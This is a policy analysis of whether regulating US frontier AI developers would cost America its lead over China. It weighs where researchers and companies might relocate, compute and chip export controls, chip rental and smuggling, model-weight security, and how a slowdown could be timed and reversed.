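Researchers can move more easily than data centers, but there is little sign that they are rushing from the United States to China. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 still did. The figure covers an established group, so it doesn't measure how many younger researchers now choose not to come, which may be the more important change. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

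AI safety law is unlikely to be the main influence on where researchers work. Pay, access to compute, family and visas affect them more directly. In September 2025, for example, the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on many new visas for skilled workers. Some researchers, like the employees who signed the July letter in favor of pacing, might even prefer stricter rules. A tight cap on research compute could change this, because researchers want to run experiments and, unlike American stem cell scientists after 2001, couldn't get around the cap with private money.

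Investors have an even stronger reason to stay. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's support. Since January 2025, the US government has banned some American investments in Chinese AI and required investors to report others. American investors are more likely to respond to a severe check by putting less money into frontier AI, or by backing American companies below the threshold.

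### Company headquarters

AI companies have occasionally talked about leaving over regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. In 2024, OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so that warning was never tested.

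In September 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* described another possible departure. The dispute was about OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, not safety tests, and $19 billion in funding was at stake. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move.

By 2026, the leading companies were asking California for more regulation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a tougher version of a law it had once opposed. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Newsom in October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. Companies planning to leave over AI rules would have little reason to ask for stricter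 ones. The leading companies might still resist a cap or a long waiting period, and they could expand abroad without moving their headquarters, which would attract much less attention than a move.

Unpredictable decisions may worry AI firms more than strict laws. AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation called his improvised restrictions worse than anything President Biden had proposed, according to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

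In response to the June order that took Anthropic's best models offline, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, urged the EU to explore bringing the company to Europe, offering "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values that suit this company". He was presenting European law as an attraction, although the EU has broader AI rules than the United States. The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) reported that Pröll didn't explain how the move could happen and expected people to doubt that it was possible. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, asked whether legal stability could make up for the lack of American compute.

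It probably couldn't, at least not quickly. The order itself would also have been an obstacle, because moving the models to Vienna would have given foreign nationals access to them. Washington lifted the restrictions within days of the letter.

Companies can leave the follower's country too. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review the deal. Manus wasn't a frontier developer, because it built its product on other companies' models, but the case shows that the leader's and follower's governments may both try to stop valuable AI companies from leaving.

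### An ally or a rival

If Anthropic moved to Austria, the United States would lose jobs, tax revenue and much of its control over the company, but China would be no closer to the frontier unless the new data centers were easier to break into. If Anthropic moved to China, Chinese developers could gain its models, methods and staff at once. In the catch-up equation, the follower would jump forward and its home-grown rate, *h*, would rise. Export controls, investment rules and the loss of American customers make a move to China very unlikely.

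A move to a country with close ties to both the United States and China is harder to judge. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is an American partner that also does a lot of business with China, so the effect of putting frontier models there depends on who can access the chips and model weights.

Friendly countries may also compete to attract companies by keeping their rules lax. Jia, Jin and Wagman describe a similar problem in data protection as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may do best by keeping its own rules lax even if all would be better off with strict ones. For AI, the United States could reduce this problem by agreeing on common rules with the few allies that could supply enough power and chips for a frontier developer. It wouldn't need China's agreement, since few American developers could move there.

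## Chips, security and how much lead there is to spend

Regulating American developers uses up part of the American lead, so the effect depends on how large the lead is and what else is changing it. The United States has far more AI compute than China, and the government uses export controls to preserve that advantage. Security also affects the lead, because a rival that steals a model saves the time it would take to build one.

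### The compute argument

Parrack argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to limit how fast its AI developers move, because its main advantage is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research.

American companies together have about nine times as much AI compute as Chinese ones. That compute is split among competitors, so a single leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. Parrack therefore estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to the square root of 3.5, which is the relationship Gan assumed.

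The American company could then match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own research compute. With 57%, twice what the Chinese company has, it could do research faster and still use the rest for safety and security. Parrack concludes that the United States could give up some of its lead and then hold or rebuild it.

Compute is also useful for running finished models. Parrack points out that even if both countries had equally good AI, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its compute into research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China. If four American companies each matched it, the United States would have 14 times as much. But Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that some of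 this U.S. capacity also helps Chinese models spread.

### Weaker assumptions

Estimates of the total US compute advantage vary. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put 77% of compute capacity in the United States and 12% in China, a ratio of about six to one. *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, gives about seven to one. It is also uncertain how compute translates into speed, and China might combine its compute in one project.

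The table recalculates Parrack's last step. The pooling row assumes that the leading Chinese developer now has 40% of China's compute, so a national project that pooled all of it would have 2.5 times as much. The last column shows how much an American company could slow down before it was no faster than its Chinese rival.

| Assumption | Compute edge | Research speed compared with Chinese rival | Share of compute needed to match rival | Room to slow down |
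|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrack's estimate | 3.5 | 1.9 | 29% | 47% |
| Total advantage is 7 to 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 37% | 39% |
| Extra compute helps less (power of 0.3, not 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 29% | 31% |
| China pools its compute | 1.4 | 1.2 | 71% | 15% |
| All three | 1.1 | 1.0 | 92% | 3% |

Pooling makes the biggest difference. A test that slowed American research by a fifth would fit within the first three rows but not the last two. A 15% cap on research compute would fit within none of them, because it would leave the company in Larsen and Dean's example with 23% of its former research compute.

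Matching China's research speed also wouldn't preserve the lead. The figure of 1.9 compares what two companies can do by themselves, but the Chinese company also gets spillovers. In the catch-up equation, a leader that slows to the rate the follower could reach without spillovers eventually loses its whole lead. If the lead is now 4 months and the leader uses twice the follower's research compute, the lead shrinks to about 2.7 months and stays there. A lead that had fallen below 2.7 months would grow back to that level.

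### Pooling, failed controls and accidents

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only a critical mass of chips, not as many as the United States. It judged that China had enough to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep pace with clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. But by 2030, a single frontier model could require millions of chips.

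Parrack replies that an American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. If the leading Chinese developer has 40% of China's compute, the fraction is 36%, which the American company could spare but which is not small. Pooling chips would also have drawbacks for China. Competing companies would have to give up control of their chips, and using them all for research would leave none for customers. The chips are also in different places and of different makes, so they would be hard to use for one training run.

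Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If the Chinese company's compute tripled, the American company would have only 1.2 times as much compute, down from 3.5 times, and its research would be less than 10% faster than the Chinese company's. But tripling compute would take time, and Chan told Congress that limited capital also holds Chinese developers back. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

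The United States might also lose its lead by accident, for example by misjudging China's progress. Parrack's point about AI workers partly addresses this risk, because a country with slightly worse models but nine times the compute could still do more with AI in most of its economy. The extra compute would help less in areas where one very capable model matters more than many good ones, which might include hacking and AI research.

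### How chip controls slow the follower

The United States restricts sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls on machines have the larger long-term effect. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints tiny circuits with very short wavelengths of light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the equipment. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to use older methods, so more of its chips are faulty and the working ones are slower. AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, the period it considers most important.

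The United States leads China by much more in chip production than in compute, because Chinese companies also use American chips. In an article from the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The United States would then produce 43 to 111 times as much as Huawei.

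*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes four ways Chinese developers get computing power from abroad. The US government has approved some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200. Smugglers bring in other chips. Foreign factories may be making chips for companies that secretly act for Chinese buyers. Chinese developers also rent American chips in foreign data centers. As a result, an American advantage of 50 to 100 times in production shrinks to only about 10 times in access.

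In the catch-up equation, chip controls mainly lower *h*, the follower's home-grown rate, while a check lowers the leader's own rate. In the main example, China's home-grown rate is 0.4 a year and the lag is 4 months. A check that slowed the United States from 1.0 to 0.8 a year would shorten the lag to 3.5 months. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, cutting Chinese research compute by 29% would bring the lag back to 4 months, but preserving the full 40% US advantage in capability would require a 75% cut.

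Chip controls may also weaken spillovers. According to Fist and colleagues, a small model gains less from training on a large model's answers, so a developer that can't build a large model benefits less from distillation.

The controls take time to work, because they don't remove the chips that Chinese companies already have. They also give those companies a reason to save compute, and *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) attributes part of their recent progress to efficiency. The controls also give Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost to Nvidia, so they could raise China's home-grown rate in the 2030s even if they lower it now. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) dismisses this worry for the near term, citing a forecast that Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's will fall from 4% in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

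The American advantage could also shrink for domestic reasons. Data centers may use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% in 2024. Fist and colleagues count fourteen states considering moratoria on building them. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. A power shortage would reduce the compute available for everything, including safety research, whereas a cap on capability research would leave chips free for other work.

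### Rented and smuggled chips

Until November 2026, renting chips was the easiest way around the controls, because export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend the law to remote access, but the Senate still hadn't passed it in May. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia.

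Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a range equivalent to 670,000 to 9 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip), with the low end more likely. It also cites an estimate of about 1 million from analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Renting that much would increase China's compute by at least 80%. If the increase is 80%, ending all rentals would cut the total by about 44%, more than enough to make up for the slowdown in the example above.

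A rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The rule works through the chips, which export law already covers, so it puts pressure on the data center's owner instead of the Chinese customer. Its effect will depend on how officials interpret "significant" and whether they can find out who is behind each account.

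Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's last two important models were two to three months behind when their weights became public. If a developer's models are each that far behind at release, the developer is five to six months behind on average when it releases a model every six months, and eight to nine months behind when it releases one a year.

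This is close to the nine months that Ahmed reported as a possible lag. Parekh describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine, after Washington and American companies acted against smuggling, rentals and distillation in the same month. If the lead grows by three months, that would roughly offset the delay from a 60-day waiting period, which Lifland expects to set back the automation of white-collar work by about 3.5 months. But Moonshot has a reason to overstate the harm if it hopes Washington will relent, and other Chinese developers could release models in between.

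Closing the rental market would make smuggling more valuable. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs $400,000, the shipments contained about 50,000 chips. That is not far below the low estimate of Huawei's output for 2026, though the smuggled chips may be less powerful. A single smuggling ring could therefore matter a lot to China, even though 50,000 chips are less than 1% of American production.

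### Could the lead grow to two years?

Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. It wants bigger enforcement budgets, tighter controls on chipmaking machines and a law that makes unauthorized distillation clearly illegal. It argues that a long lead would also make safety easier, because companies in a close race feel pressure to skip tests.

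Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition and from American companies having access to chips that don't go to China. It gives no calculation for the figure of 12 to 24 months.

Fist and colleagues make a similar claim in more detail. They put the present lead at about 8 months and think policy could extend it to more than two years. Stopping distillation would add about 7 months, by an industry estimate, and tighter chip controls would add "several months". The present lead and the gain from stopping distillation total about 15 months, so the chip controls would have to add at least nine months to reach two years.

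Their estimate of how fast efficiency improves provides another check on these figures. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a country with a tenth of the compute can train the same model about a year later, and one with a hundredth about two years later. A study that Anthropic cites projects an American compute advantage of about 11 to one if the government tightens the controls, or a lead of a little over 12 months. Fist and colleagues expect well over 100 to one, or more than 24 months. The low end of Anthropic's range therefore looks plausible, but the high end requires keeping almost all American chips from Chinese developers. If efficiency improves more slowly than tenfold a year, both leads would be longer.

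Some experts writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reject the idea that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. They also reject the idea that the country can't risk regulating AI at home. If they are right that denying access doesn't work, the United States has less of a lead to give up by regulating.

### A lead that a rival can steal

A long lead is of little use if China can steal the best American model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the policy institute RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the data center. Of the five security levels it defines, SL1 should stop amateurs, SL4 should stop routine operations by leading cyber powers, and SL5 should stop those countries' highest-priority operations. Parrack cites the report to argue that frontier companies are not on course to withstand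 attacks by a state and would probably need help.

Since then, RAND has estimated that a strongly protected data center for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million at a larger scale, and that companies could build one with existing hardware. That is a small fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic has committed to compute. But the estimate doesn't cover the much larger clusters where hundreds of researchers train new models. Fist and colleagues write that no commercial AI data center is close to SL5 and that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights.

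Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts. Hacktron reached the company's internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. A rival would learn a lot about OpenAI's methods from that code, and a state has far more resources than a start-up. The break-in doesn't show that Hacktron could have copied the model weights, which companies usually guard more closely.

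A check that required better security could therefore leave the United States with a larger usable lead, even if it slowed research. Suppose the lead is 8 months and there is a 50% chance that China steals the best model. If theft wipes out the lead, the expected lead is 4 months. A security requirement that slowed US research by 2 months would shorten the lead to 6 months, but it would raise the expected lead if it reduced the chance of theft below 33%. If the lead were only 3 months, the same requirement would lower the expected lead from 1.5 months to 1, even if it prevented theft completely.

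Only some checks help protect models from theft. A waiting period or a cap on compute helps only if the company uses the time to improve security. Some checks could make theft easier. Embedded evaluators are additional people with inside access, and Fist and colleagues warn that technology for verifying what happens in a data center may give attackers new ways in.

Parrack makes both the security argument and the compute argument, but each weakens the other. If compute is the real American advantage, theft does less lasting damage. Half a year after a theft, a leader that still did research 1.9 times as fast would be almost 3 months ahead again if the follower stole nothing more, but a leader that had slowed to the follower's speed would not regain its lead. Theft is therefore most dangerous during a slowdown, so a government that plans to slow its companies has a reason to secure them first.

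### Slowing down and speeding up again

Under AI Futures Project's plan, the government would give up some of its lead over China to slow AI development, but would speed it up again if China got close to catching up.

The United States couldn't use up its whole lead, because it would need time to react. Suppose it wants to keep a lead of at least 2 months, its estimate of the lead may be wrong by 2 months, and 6 months pass between China getting too close and American research returning to full speed. If the check slows research by a fifth, the United States loses another 1.2 months of lead during that delay, so it has to start lifting the check when the measured lead falls to 5.2 months. If the check halves research speed, it has to start at 7 months. The table shows how long each check could last if China kept its present pace.

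| Lead at the start | Check that slows research by a fifth | Check that halves research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Can't begin | Can't begin |
| 8 months | 14 months | 2 months |
| 15 months (8 plus 7 from stopping distillation) | 49 months | 16 months |
| 24 months | 94 months | 34 months |

China would probably slow down as well, which would lengthen these periods. Even so, a strict cap would be hard to justify on this basis with the present lead, though a 15-month lead would be long enough to allow one. This is a good reason to tighten chip controls and stop distillation before imposing a heavy check.

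The United States could also use more of its lead if it measured that lead better. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. The government would then know how much American research had slowed, but not what Chinese developers were doing. Public tests help only when a Chinese company releases a model, and releases may soon be a year apart. Fist and colleagues therefore want intelligence agencies to track where Chinese companies have large amounts of compute and how they use it.

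How quickly companies could restart depends on the type of restriction. Under a cap on research compute, they would still have their chips and staff, and could move chips from serving customers back to research within days or weeks, though they would have to raise prices or ration access. Training a new model would take months more. After a long pause in chip purchases or data center construction, a restart could take years.

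The government would also have to be willing to let research speed up again. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly, so a slowdown might be more popular than ending it. If the government had slowed research because models were unsafe, it would have to lift the restrictions whether or not the models had become safe, and when they were more capable than before.

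### If AI speeds up its own development

Critics think a small mistake could put a country behind permanently. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, compares AI with the nuclear arms race. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have built more and caught up. But with AI that improves itself, the leading country has better tools for building the next generation. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who thinks a country that fell behind might never catch up.

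Measuring the lag in months understates the danger. If AI made research ten times as fast, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the six-month delay before a restart would equal five years. A plan that would work at today's research speed could then fail because officials took too long to agree that there was a problem. This is a problem for AI Futures Project, which would prefer most of the slowdown to come late.

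But a lost lead may not be permanent. If an American company could do research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival with equally good AI, the rival would need AI that sped up research at least 1.9 times as much as the American company's to stay ahead. A lead of a few weeks probably wouldn't be enough, though a lead of a year might be. Under the weakest assumptions in the earlier table, the American company would have almost no speed advantage with equally good AI, so even a small Chinese lead could grow. The critics' case therefore depends as much on how well compute would protect the United States from a mistake as on how fast AI improves itself.

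Self-improvement also makes theft more damaging. Harjas argues that if China stole an AI system that could do research better than people, the United States would lose its lead at the worst possible moment. A company that built such a system quickly but failed to protect it could also lose the race, though Thiessen treats slowing down as the main way to lose.

### The view from China

In the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, Qi quoted experts who think American calls to slow down AI and American refusals to accept a moratorium are both meant to contain China. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under China's commerce ministry, blamed zero-sum thinking and warned that it was splitting the supply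 chain.

They are partly right about the aims. Amodei asked for tighter chip controls along with a slowdown, and Anthropic says openly that it wants democracies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. But this doesn't show that the safety concerns are a pretext, because a company that believed AI was dangerous and distrusted the Chinese government would ask for the same two things.

The suspicion matters because it makes China less likely to slow down too. If both countries slowed down equally, neither would lose ground to the other. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Fist and colleagues also think a longer lead would give Washington more influence in negotiations. But tighter controls could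 confirm Beijing's belief that their real purpose is containment. An agreement would also need a way for each side to check the other's data centers, and by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on the technology for those checks.
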